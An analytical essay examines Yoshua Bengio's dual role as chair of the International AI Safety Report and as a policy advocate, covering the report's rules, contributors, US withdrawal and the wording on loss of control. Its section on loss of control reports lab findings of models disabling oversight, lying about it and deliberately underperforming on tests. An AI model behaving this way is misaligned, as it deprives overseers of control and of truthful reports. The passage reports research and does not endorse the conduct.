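# Assessment chairs who are also public advocates: Yoshua Bengio and the International AI Safety Report

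## What a scientific assessment is and why the chair's views matter

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks. General-purpose AI means systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as chatbots and coding agents. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the report since governments agreed to set it up in November 2023, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated experts to advise him. The report makes no policy recommendations, but Bengio has made several in his own name and has publicly backed particular AI laws while chair. The closest precedent is in climate science, where chairs of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research,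 have also spoken on policy while in office.

### What an assessment does

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge the state of the evidence on a question for governments. They collect the existing studies, decide how much weight each one deserves, and explain how far the evidence goes and where specialists still disagree, for readers who have neither the time nor the training to do this themselves. They usually produce no new data, whereas a research paper presents a new result that a sceptical reader can check by repeating the experiment. An opinion letter states what its signatories believe or want, and nobody expects it to set out the other side's best evidence. The UK government (2023) used the term "scientific assessment" in this sense when it announced the report, promising "a scientific assessment of existing research" on frontier AI (the most capable models of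 the day) and a list of priorities for further work.

Governments pay for the selecting and weighing of studies, which is also the part of an assessment that outsiders can least easily check. Bengio (2024) writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his own website, that the interim version of the report had 40 pages of citations. No minister will read those papers. If the writers gave one study too much weight, somebody has to go through the same literature and reach a different judgement to expose the mistake, because a failed replication won't. So the reader of an assessment relies on the people who made it, and on the procedure they followed, far more than the reader of a paper does.

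Governments want scientific assessments partly because they have to make decisions about AI before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this as an "evidence dilemma" in the report's second edition. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Governments can use an assessment to see how much is known when they have to decide, though it cannot remove the dilemma. Ministers gave a second reason in a statement to the UK Parliament after the 2023 summit, saying that those attending had agreed that decisions on AI safety must rest on appropriate evidence "in order to maintain public trust". A shared assessment can also save governments an argument about the facts when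 they negotiate over AI. Bengio called the 2025 report "a common basis for policymakers around the world" in the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*.

A shared description is more likely to be accepted if it is policy-neutral, meaning that it informs a policy choice without recommending one. The same press release named China, France and the United States among the countries behind the report. These governments want different things from AI, and a recommendation requires both evidence and a view on how much risk is tolerable and who should bear the cost of reducing it. Expertise in machine learning doesn't settle either of those questions. Bengio wrote in his 2024 post that the report made no recommendations "as requested", so the restriction was part of the assignment.

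Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank's analysis, doubted that one body could provide both the science and the diplomatic acceptance. It proposed keeping a separate annual assessment of advanced AI's risks, led mainly by independent scientists, alongside a broader UN process. It argued that the subject moves too fast and is too technical for the UN's way of working, and that a purely scientist-led process inside the UN might dilute the content on risk and lack the legitimacy that comes from including every state. Under that proposal, an assessment like Bengio's draws its authority mostly from its scientists, so who they are matters more.

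### How the report began

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had proposed an expert panel on the state of AI science the week before. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said the idea was inspired by the way governments had set up the IPCC, reported that every country present had committed to nominate experts, and named Bengio as chair of the "inaugural report". The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the formal statement issued the same day, says that the countries at Bletchley agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report and that the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was the commissioning body. Bengio was to chair the report's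 writing group, with advice from an Expert Advisory Panel of national representatives. Four guiding principles followed while the report was being prepared. The UK government listed them as comprehensiveness, objectivity, transparency and scientific assessment.

Bengio's team delivered an interim report at the AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024. By Bengio's count, more than 70 experts had contributed, including 32 nominated by governments and international bodies. The first full report came out on 29 January 2025, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. AI capabilities then advanced too quickly for a yearly report to keep up, so the Office of the Chair released two shorter Key Updates that year. The first, on 15 October, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management. The second full report appeared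 on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. According to the press release, over 100 experts were involved (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

A third report is possible but unconfirmed. On its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government mentions "future reports" but gives no dates. It commits to providing the secretariat (the staff who organise the work) until countries agree on a long-term home for the report. It confirms Bengio as Chair "for 2025" and names nobody for later years. He signed the 2026 edition as Chair, and planning for that edition took place during his confirmed term, from February to July 2025. Bengio has also taken on a second assessment. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) lists him as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose first comprehensive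 report the UN (2026) expects in 2027.

### The Chair

Bengio's standing alone made him an obvious choice for chair. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. He founded Mila, a research institute in Montréal, and the UK government described him in 2025 as the most cited computer scientist in the world. He already sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Body when the UK appointed him.

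By then he was also warning publicly about the dangers of AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK* announced his appointment about six months later. His views were therefore public when the government chose him, and it almost certainly knew them.

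A government that insisted on a chair with no opinion about AI risk would have had to pass over most of the people who had thought hard about it, including sceptics. That is a fair defence of appointing someone with views. It is a weaker defence of a chair who keeps campaigning after the appointment, because a person can hold a view on the evidence without urging legislators to pass a particular bill. The terms for holding a view and for campaigning therefore need some care.

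### Advocacy, bias and conflict of interest

*Advocacy* is publicly urging a particular law, policy or government action. An example is Bengio's 2024 letter supporting SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Because advocacy is public, it is easy to document.

Here, *bias* means a strongly held view on the matter under assessment, whether or not the holder gains anything from it. For example, a chair convinced that AI systems will one day escape human control might read an ambiguous laboratory result as confirmation when a colleague would have called it inconclusive. A chair can be biased in this sense even if they are entirely sincere and have never spoken to a journalist.

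A *conflict of interest* is a financial, professional or other interest that could impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Bengio and colleagues thank reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, among other companies. A reviewer who comments on a passage about their employer's safeguards has a conflict of interest even if every comment is correct, because a conflict depends on the person's position, whatever their motives.

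A person can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A rule that forbids a chair to campaign will therefore stop the advocacy but leave the bias unchanged. Readers would have less reason to suspect the chair, but they would also know less about the chair's views. Disclosing shareholdings and employers addresses conflicts of interest, and would not have covered anything in the two letters of 2023.

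### Three ways advocacy could matter

A chair's advocacy could change the assessment's content, lower trust in content that is sound, or lead readers to mistake the chair's opinions for the report's findings. Critics and defenders of outspoken scientists often fail to address each other's arguments because they have different effects in mind, and evidence about one effect may have no bearing on the others.

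A chair who wants a law passed has a motive to make the evidence seem to support it. The chair can do this subtly, by influencing who writes a chapter, which risks get one, how much space a dissenting study receives, and which reviewers' comments lead to a revision. The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives the writing team joint discretion over the text "under the leadership of the Chair", who bears ultimate responsibility for it. The chair therefore has an opportunity to shape the content, but shares it with more than 30 writers.

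Agreement between the report and its Chair is weak evidence of slant, because Bengio may have formed his views by reading the same studies. A slanted report would repeatedly depart from the literature it cites, in the direction of the policies he favours. Someone could check for this by comparing the report's claims with the cited papers, or by comparing successive drafts with the reviewers' comments to see which objections the writers rejected. Testimony from contributors who disagree with Bengio would also help. Contributors to the 2026 edition include Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a Senior Adviser. Both are Princeton computer scientists, and they have argued at length that AI is a more ordinary technology than Bengio believes. A complaint from either about suppressed text would deserve serious attention. Their silence would be some evidence against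 slant, but not much, since contributors have many reasons to keep quiet. A chair who is anxious to appear neutral may also let the writers understate a risk, so any check should look for errors in both directions.

The Chair's advocacy can lower trust in the report even if every sentence in it is accurate, and careful review of the text cannot prevent this. A legislator who opposes AI regulation might put the report aside after learning that the Chair has campaigned for regulation. That is not unreasonable for someone who cannot check how the evidence was weighed and has to judge by the people who weighed it. It would still be a failure of the assessment, because governments commissioned it partly to keep public trust.

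The best evidence on whether a chair's advocacy affects trust in an assessment would come from an experiment in which researchers give two randomly chosen groups the same findings, tell only one group about the chair's campaigning, and ask both how far they believe the findings. Statements by politicians are harder to interpret, because someone who already dislikes the findings may cite the chair's advocacy as a respectable reason to reject them even if it did not affect their opinion. Governments' behaviour is also hard to interpret. The UK government named the United States among the report's backers in January 2025, but the country does not appear in the list of nominating countries that Bengio and colleagues printed a year later. A new administration with a different AI policy would be enough to explain its absence. Attributing the absence to Bengio's advocacy would require statements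 or documents from American officials that connect the two.

A reader can completely trust an accurate report and still credit it with something that only its Chair has said. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from February 2026, shows how easily this could happen. Bengio said it was in countries' "rational interest" to end up with an international agreement on AI. The journalist noted that he was speaking as a researcher, not as Chair. But he was in the news that month because the report had just come out, and readers who skim the interview or see the quotation second-hand will likely miss that qualification.

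Bengio's own summary of the interim report is a subtler case. One of its "main takeaways" is that the decisions of societies and policymakers will shape the course of AI, and he continues that "we should take advantage of our collective agency" as soon as possible. An assessment can make the first point, but the second urges action, if only in general terms, and the post doesn't mark where the summary ends and Bengio's own advice begins. When the UK government summarised the conclusion of the full report the following January, it wrote that outcomes depend on the choices policymakers make, without recommending any action.

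The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the Chair's views. This helps people who read the report, but people who have only seen an interview with Bengio are more likely to confuse his views with its findings. Researchers could measure this confusion by showing people a mix of statements from the report and from Bengio's interviews and asking which source each came from. A simpler method is to count the news articles and speeches that say the report recommends a treaty or law, since it recommends neither.

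## Who decides what the International AI Safety Report says

Bengio has the final say over every sentence of the International AI Safety Report, and no adviser, reviewer or government can overrule him. His authority comes from the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a 33-paragraph set of principles and procedures that the UK government published on 1 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. The document also commits the report to weighing evidence impartially, being open about contributors' interests and staying neutral on policy.

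### The rules of February 2024

Under the principles, reports should evaluate evidence "with objectivity and impartiality", state where experts agree, and explain where and why they disagree. They should be transparent about their sources and about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". They must not make policy recommendations. Nothing in the principles' 33 paragraphs restricts what the Chair or a writer says outside the report, so Bengio could campaign for a bill without breaking the principles. Only the Chair has the job of making sure that the text is impartial.

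The Chair has final authority over the report's scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, "including wording in the final version". He also appoints the Senior Advisers. His power over scope may matter more for slant than his power over wording, which tends to get more attention. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped these topics to concentrate on "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, but kept the section on loss of control. In his foreword, Bengio explained that the change followed extensive consultation and helped the report complement the UN's scientific panel. That is a sensible reason, but a chair's priorities can shape such a decision without making any sentence in the report inaccurate, and the 2024 rules let him make it alone.

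Governments comment on the report through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one member, who does not have to be a scientist. The panel meets at least twice while a report is being prepared, and Bengio chairs the meetings. The secretariat convenes them, collates the members' comments and coordinates the edits that follow. It also advises Bengio on which writers to recruit and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Its staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the government that commissioned the report, and at Mila, the institute Bengio founded.

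Accounts differ on who agreed to these arrangements. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), the Carnegie Endowment paper that proposed a separate annual assessment, says the UK established the procedures "unilaterally" and gave the Chair "full editorial control". Kwan Yee Ng, one of the paper's many co-authors, has written for all three editions of the report, so this is not a hostile outsider's description. Five months after the paper, the UK government described the principles and procedures as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both accounts could be true if British officials drafted the rules and the panel then accepted them. In February 2024 the UK government said the principles drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, but it did not copy the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which governments approve the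 summary line by line.

The procedures covered only the interim and final versions of the first report, and paragraph 14 called for a review and update before any further report came out. There is little sign that this happened. The UK government's notice page for the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), logs only one change since it was first published, a new list of panel members on 4 July 2025, when planning for the second report was nearly over. The report has since moved to its own website, so a later revision of the rules may exist, but Bengio and colleagues don't mention one in their account of how they produced the 2026 edition. The old rules probably stayed in use out of habit.

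The description of the panel changed during 2025. The UK government's July list, *International AI Safety Report*, says members are to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. By November, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) said that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorsed no policy. The International AI Safety Report's press release for the 2026 edition still describes the report as "backed by" the panel. Readers could easily take that to mean that thirty governments had approved the text, which none of them has the power to do.

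### A sentence about losing control

Experts disagree sharply about whether people will one day be unable to direct or stop advanced AI systems. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had to describe the odds in words that both sceptics and alarmed researchers could accept. It states that "the overall likelihood of extreme control failures remains highly contentious". The published report does not include earlier drafts or reviewers' comments, so readers can see only part of the sentence's history.

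The report's passage on loss of control began with 16 writers appointed by Bengio. They placed it between the views of researchers who saw little progress towards the kinds of systems that others fear and those of several hundred AI researchers who had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The writers pointed out that this statement does not explicitly mention loss of control, and that scientists' opinions cannot replace research. The passage doesn't mention that Bengio signed the statement.

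Outside review of the interim edition was narrow. In his closing note, Bengio wrote that he and his colleagues had "intentionally excluded" private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, and had consulted only a few civil society organisations. The acknowledgements thank five UK-based bodies for comments and support, including the government's AI Safety Institute, which also hosted the secretariat. The exclusion of companies did not apply to the panel, where Japan's nominee came from Sony.

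The panel commented on the full draft and then saw a near-final version. If a member had wanted to replace "highly contentious" with "very low", the secretariat would have collated the comment, and Bengio and the secretariat would have tried to get the panel to agree. If they had failed, Bengio would have decided, and the member could then have asked for a note of disagreement in a footnote or an appendix. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland had his disagreement recorded, and he objected to the negative tone of the whole report without singling out the sentence with "highly contentious". The other 31 members may have agreed with that sentence or thought it not worth a footnote.

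Bengio had signed the extinction statement and controlled the report's wording, yet the published text called the likelihood contentious and discounted that statement. This is some evidence that he did not use his final say to insert his own estimate, but it is limited because it concerns one sentence and nobody outside the process knows what the first draft looked like. A sceptic might also complain that "contentious" gives too much credit to a scenario they consider remote. Deciding between those readings would take the drafts and the comments, and the rules don't require anyone to publish either.

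### Who contributed

The number of people involved in the report grew between editions, mostly because there were more outside reviewers. The figures below come from each edition's contributor lists and acknowledgements. "Writers" includes lead writers and chapter leads.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second full report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel nominators | 30 countries, EU, UN | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD | 29 countries, EU, UN, OECD |
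| Writers | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| Senior Advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Non-company organisations that commented | 5 | 19 | 30 |
| Companies that reviewed drafts | 0 | 14 | 18 |

Governments have chosen different kinds of people for the panel. China, Germany and India nominated AI researchers, while France and the United Arab Emirates sent officials. By July 2025 the American member was a government lawyer. Some of these people can contest a technical claim about loss of control on its merits, but others would have to rely on colleagues at home. Australia had no nominee in July 2025 and later chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

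Bengio rebuilt the writing group for the second report. Only 13 of its 33 writers had worked on the 2025 edition, and two new lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, took over. Of the 24 Senior Advisers, 23 stayed on from the year before. A chair could use his power of appointment to get a compliant team, but the lists don't suggest that Bengio did. The sceptic Sayash Kapoor, for example, joined the writers for the 2025 edition and stayed for the next.

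The Senior Advisers also hold opposing views. Narayanan, who shares Kapoor's scepticism, has served on all three editions. So has Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has argued for years that AI systems could escape human control. Hinton, who shares Bengio's fears about extinction, joined for the 2025 edition. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and is a scathing critic of those fears, is on none of the lists. That may be entirely because he worked at Meta when Bengio chose the first advisers, since Pascale Fung's entry includes a note that she advised the report before joining Meta.

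Under the rules, the Senior Advisers give the writers "direction, advice, and support". They have no vote, and they can't have a dissent recorded, because the procedure for disputes covers only panel members. If Narayanan objected to a sentence about loss of control and Bengio kept it, Narayanan would have fewer formal options than a trade ministry official on the panel. His name would still appear, since the rules give every writer and Senior Adviser "shared credit". The presence of well-known sceptics therefore shows that Bengio was willing to hear objections and gave people who might expose a distortion a chance to see the text, but it doesn't show how often their objections changed it.

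After the interim edition, Bengio opened the review to companies, arguing that they drive advances in AI and publish much of the research on its risks. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) thanked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, among others, and OpenAI joined the reviewers a year later. For the 2026 edition, the reviewers, the panel and the Senior Advisers all received a consolidated draft. The Chair and the writers then took up comments "where appropriate", and no published rule required them to answer the ones they rejected.

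At least five of the 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition also employed one of its writers: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. People can still review a colleague's work rigorously, but these five reviews were not fully independent of the report's writers.

### The United States leaves the panel

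The United States took part in all of the first report and much of the second. Its first panel member was Saif M. Khan, a senior adviser to the commerce secretary on critical and emerging technologies, according to *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), an announcement by ELLIS Alicante, the research institute of Spain's nominee. Khan appears in the contributor lists from May 2024 and January 2025.

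The United States stayed on the panel after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In July, the UK government named Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, as the American member. In November, Bengio and colleagues still counted 30 countries on the panel. The 2026 edition, published in February, did not list the United States among its nominators. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), gives the number of nations as 29.

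Bengio confirmed at the launch that the United States had declined to sign the final report, though he said it had given feedback on earlier versions. The Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision. US officials may have disliked something in the text, or they may have been following a general policy, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

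Remarks by Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, suggest that the US kept its name off the report because of its general policy on AI. Mint's *US totally rejects global AI governance*, an AFP report from the India summit later that February, quotes him rejecting global governance of AI outright. He complained that too many international forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", and gave the UN's dialogue on AI governance as an example. He also argued that a policy focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition. An administration with these views has reason to keep its name off a report about AI risks, whoever chairs it. However, Kratsios did not mention Bengio or the report in the remarks that Mint printed, so the link is an inference.

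It is not clear what signing would have involved, because the 2024 rules don't mention a signature. Panel members give advice and can ask for a note of disagreement, and according to the report's disclaimer, the text doesn't represent the views of the governments behind it. If the United States objected to particular passages, it could have used such a note, as Ireland had. Removing its name was a stronger protest, and the report lost the backing of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. A country can't change the text by withdrawing, but a chair who expects a withdrawal might soften the text to prevent it, and outsiders would find that very hard to detect.

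### What readers can learn about contributors' interests

The report gives readers only part of the transparency about interests that the 2024 principles call for. All three editions name the writers and Senior Advisers with their affiliations. The first two also name the panel members and their affiliations, but the 2026 edition lists only the countries and organisations that nominated them, with a link to a web page for the names. A few entries record a change of job, such as Paul Christiano's move from Senior Adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The interim edition also puts an asterisk beside every reference published by an AI company, and beside preprints where at least half the authors work for one. These marks help readers see when the evidence for a safeguard comes from the firm that sells it.

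None of the contributor lists gives shareholdings, research grants, consulting work or past employers, and none of the editions has a declaration of interests in its table of contents. Affiliations can be a poor substitute for this information. Clare, one of the two lead writers in 2026, is listed as "Independent", so readers can't tell from his affiliation who pays him. The same edition thanks dozens of informal reviewers by name alone, so readers would have to know already that one of them, James Manyika, is a senior executive at Google.

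Bengio's own entry lists LawZero, the AI safety nonprofit he founded, in the 2026 edition but not in the 2025 one. Readers who know what LawZero does can therefore see that he leads an organisation with a stake in how seriously people take AI risk. The entry doesn't show which letters he has signed or which bills he has supported, and the rules don't clearly require it to. The document doesn't define "interests", which could mean only financial interests or could also include public commitments. The secretariat may hold fuller declarations privately, which could help Bengio manage conflicts among his contributors but wouldn't help readers judge his own.

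### Advice and control

Apart from Bengio, everyone with a formal role advises. Panel members comment and can have their disagreements published, Senior Advisers guide the writers, and outside reviewers send comments. The writers have more influence than these groups because they produce the text, and all three editions give them shared discretion over it under the Chair's leadership. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 17, which would settle a deadlock between the Chair and the writers in the Chair's favour, unless they never reach one.

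The UK government has a different kind of power. It commissioned the report, hosts part of the secretariat in one of its departments, and announced Bengio's extension as Chair for a single year, and the Crown owns the copyright. The government could have looked for another Chair when that year ended. But the 2024 rules contain no procedure for removing a Chair partway through a report, and Bengio wrote in two forewords that the government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". The government has claimed that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This can't be literally true, because the same page describes a panel of national representatives and a review with valuable input from industry leaders, but it is believable that neither group could dictate the text.

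Beyond this, the restraints on Bengio are informal. A writer can resign, an adviser can complain to a newspaper, and a government can withdraw. The threat of public embarrassment probably restrains a scientist whose authority rests on his reputation. It works best against gross distortion, because few people would resign over an adjective or the order of two paragraphs, but many such small choices could add up to a consistent bias.

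There is nevertheless a good case for giving one scientist the final say. Pouget and colleagues describe the alternative at the IPCC, where representatives of 195 states approve the summary for policymakers line by line and a full assessment takes five to seven years. Bengio's team produced its interim report in about six months. An AI report that took five years would describe systems nobody uses any more. Government approval can also distort the science. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise, and they expect the risk of distortion to be greatest where the evidence is most uncertain, for example when authors attach likelihoods to future scenarios. The sentence on loss of control is of this kind, and thirty governments might negotiate it into something meaningless.

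These arguments against government control would support a committee of scientists as much as a single chair. Pouget and colleagues recommended giving editorial control of future reports to "an international group of independent academics". They also describe a UN committee on radiation whose scientists write reports that governments review but do not approve, although they doubt that involving governments so lightly would suit AI. A committee would make it harder for one person to decide a close call based on their own convictions.

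The case for Bengio's sole authority has to rest on what happens when scientists disagree. Narayanan and Russell could argue about loss of control for months without agreeing, and a committee that included both might vote or settle on a sentence vague enough to offend neither. A chair can decide and meet the deadline. It is also clear who is responsible if the chair decides badly, while committee members can blame each other.

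Giving Bengio "ultimate responsibility" for the report is only useful if he has to explain his decisions, and the rules on this are weak. He doesn't have to give reasons when he overrides a panel member, or tell readers when he has overridden a writer. The interim edition includes Ireland's objection that the tone was too negative, but no answer from Bengio.

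## How the reports word agreement, disagreement and scope

Bengio did not answer Ireland's objections in the interim report, but the next edition partly addressed them. Comparing the wording of the three reports shows this change, how their treatment of loss of control changed, and where Bengio's own judgement as Chair may have affected the text.

### Ireland's two objections

The interim report of May 2024 has a page headed "Differing views", where Bengio printed two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. In the first, Seoighe objected to the report's tone. He accepted that the writers had described AI's future as open, but thought their language could still suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the second, he asked for later editions to say more about how generative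 AI affects information, education and democratic processes, and about the regulatory approaches that might limit the harm. He also asked for coverage of human rights assessments carried out before developers build or deploy a system, and called its absence a "significant omission".

Bengio's own note comes just before that page. He wrote that balance had been "especially important" to him and that he hoped the next report would draw on more of the literature, be more explicit about how convincing individual studies were, and cover the environment and unequal access to AI's benefits more fully. None of these improvements concerns tone or human rights. He may have written the note before he saw Seoighe's entries, which came at the near-final stage.

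Two passages in the January 2025 edition read like a response to Seoighe on tone. On the opening page, Bengio and his writers said that "in most applications, AI helps individuals and organisations be more effective". The same page of the interim report has no similar sentence. They headed their last key finding "AI does not happen to us" and warned under it that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism", which is close to Seoighe's complaint. Nobody credited him with the change, and by then the writers had also heard from many other scientists, companies and policymakers.

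Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site, covered the full report in *‘The stakes are high’* (2025). Seoighe told the site that Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with the objection in later ones. One visible result is in the section on jobs, where the writers now cite the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Seoighe also said that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group, though the contributor list has her among the Senior Advisers. She was one of the Irish experts he had put in touch with the report's team.

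Seoighe's request for an account of regulation was less successful. The 2025 report kept mainly to technical methods and said it would not discuss how different approaches to regulation might affect the pace of AI. He nevertheless seemed content by January 2025, and he defended the report's focus on risks. His case is decent evidence that a panel member could get changes by objecting. But these changes required little compromise from Bengio, since the report could cite the Universal Declaration without weakening any claim about AI risk.

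Neither of the full reports lists a page of differing views in its table of contents. Members may have settled their disputes during drafting, as Ireland did over human rights, recorded them in a footnote, as the rules allow, or let them drop. The contributors' general admission of disagreement also became milder. In 2024 and 2025 they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", while in 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that contributors "differ on some points". The 2026 report's narrower scope may have left them less to argue about, but this was also the edition that the United States declined to sign.

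### Loss of control in three editions

All three reports have a section on loss of control. The table compares what the writers said in each.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as loss of control | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control" | The same, but regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" |
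| AI systems of the day | "No significant loss of control risk" | Not capable of it, though some have "rudimentary versions" of relevant abilities | "Early signs" of relevant abilities, at levels too low for loss of control |
| Expert views on likelihood | Implausible; likely; or "low-likelihood" but severe enough to consider | Implausible; likely; or "modest-likelihood" but severe enough to consider | Implausible; or likely enough to "merit attention" given the severity |
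| Worst outcome considered | Catastrophic harm to humans | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity | Marginalisation or extinction of humanity |
| Main evidence | Mathematical models and a few early experiments | The same, plus tests of new models such as OpenAI's o1 | Laboratory tests in which models evade oversight or recognise that they are in a test |
| Why experts disagree | No agreed method for estimating likelihood or timing | Evidence that is hard to interpret and extrapolate | Different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them |

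The middle group of experts saw a "low-likelihood" risk in the first edition and a "modest-likelihood" one in the second. The writers cite no survey for the change, so the experts may have become more worried, or the writers may just have preferred a different adjective. In 2026 the summary of opinion no longer included the group that considered loss of control likely, which made the range of views look narrower and less alarming. The first change made experts sound more worried and the second made them sound less so, which doesn't suggest a steady push from the Chair but does show how much freedom the writers had. None of the three sections gives a percentage or the number of experts who hold each view, so "some experts" could be a tenth of the field or half of it. The reports also lack the fixed vocabulary for likelihood that the IPCC uses.

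The interim report noted that the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction does not explicitly mention loss of control. The 2025 writers dropped this caveat and wrote instead that loss of control "was among the concerns that recently led" people to sign. They added that the signatories included pioneers of the field and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The only source they cite for the new claim is the statement itself, which gives no reasons, though the claim is probably true of many signatories, who had voiced this fear elsewhere. This is the clearest shift toward the Chair's view across the three sections, and the writers again left out that he had signed the statement. The shift didn't last, since the 2026 section does not quote the statement.

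The writers also name more famous people on the worried side. In every edition they mention that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founders of computing and its theory, had raised the possibility of losing control of machines. They cite several sceptics in the references but name none in the text of any of the sections. They did explain the sceptics' reasons more clearly over time. In 2024 they reported only the argument that there had been little progress towards the kind of AI that others fear. In 2026 they reported the arguments that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it does serious harm.

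The evidence itself changed a good deal. In 2024 it was largely mathematical models of idealised agents pursuing a goal. In these models, a capable enough agent tends to evade oversight, gather resources and avoid being switched off, because an overseer might interfere with almost any goal. The interim report warned that most of this work assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have substantial influence over the goals of a real system. The 2025 report said more bluntly that some key models "wrongly assume" that an AI system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way, a criticism that a slanted report would probably not have volunteered.

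By 2026 the report could describe experiments on actual models. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their deployment. The report also describes failures. Agents lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, a key step in copying themselves. It adds that current systems "do not consistently demonstrate these capabilities in deployment". Its evidence ends at the end of November 2025, so "current" refers to the systems of that date.

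These passages usually keep evidence apart from forecast. They put findings in the present or past tense and say when a finding comes from a laboratory, and they introduce predictions with "some experts believe" or a condition. For example, the 2025 edition says that if progress is extremely rapid, it is "impossible to rule out" that AI will become capable enough for loss of control within several years, and that if progress is slower, this is unlikely. The report attributes this forecast to no one else, and this forecast is more reassuring than one would expect if Bengio had bent the text to his own views. The 2026 edition takes more of its forecasting from outside, using scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and predictions developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys forecasters.

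In 2026, the writers list AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals among the possible remedies for loss of control, and say these systems could help oversee less reliable agents. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, works on systems of this kind, and the writers don't mention the connection. The passage is only two sentences in a long list of methods, so it hardly biases the section, but a published declaration of interests would have let readers notice the connection.

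### The Chair's note on o3

The first full report covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced early test results for its then-unreleased o3 model, and Bengio added a two-page Chair's note. He wrote that o3 had done significantly better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one of them it had achieved a breakthrough that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that the consequences for AI risks could be "profound".

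He also said there was no public information about how o3 performed on open-ended, real-world tasks, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. He added that the model's abilities might help defenders too.

The note is short, but three of the report's key findings refer readers to it in a footnote, including those on the pace of progress and on the difficulty of making decisions with little evidence. Through these footnotes, Bengio's own reading of a company announcement became a comment on conclusions that 96 experts had helped to produce. Bengio doesn't say in the note whether the panel or the Senior Advisers saw it before it was published.

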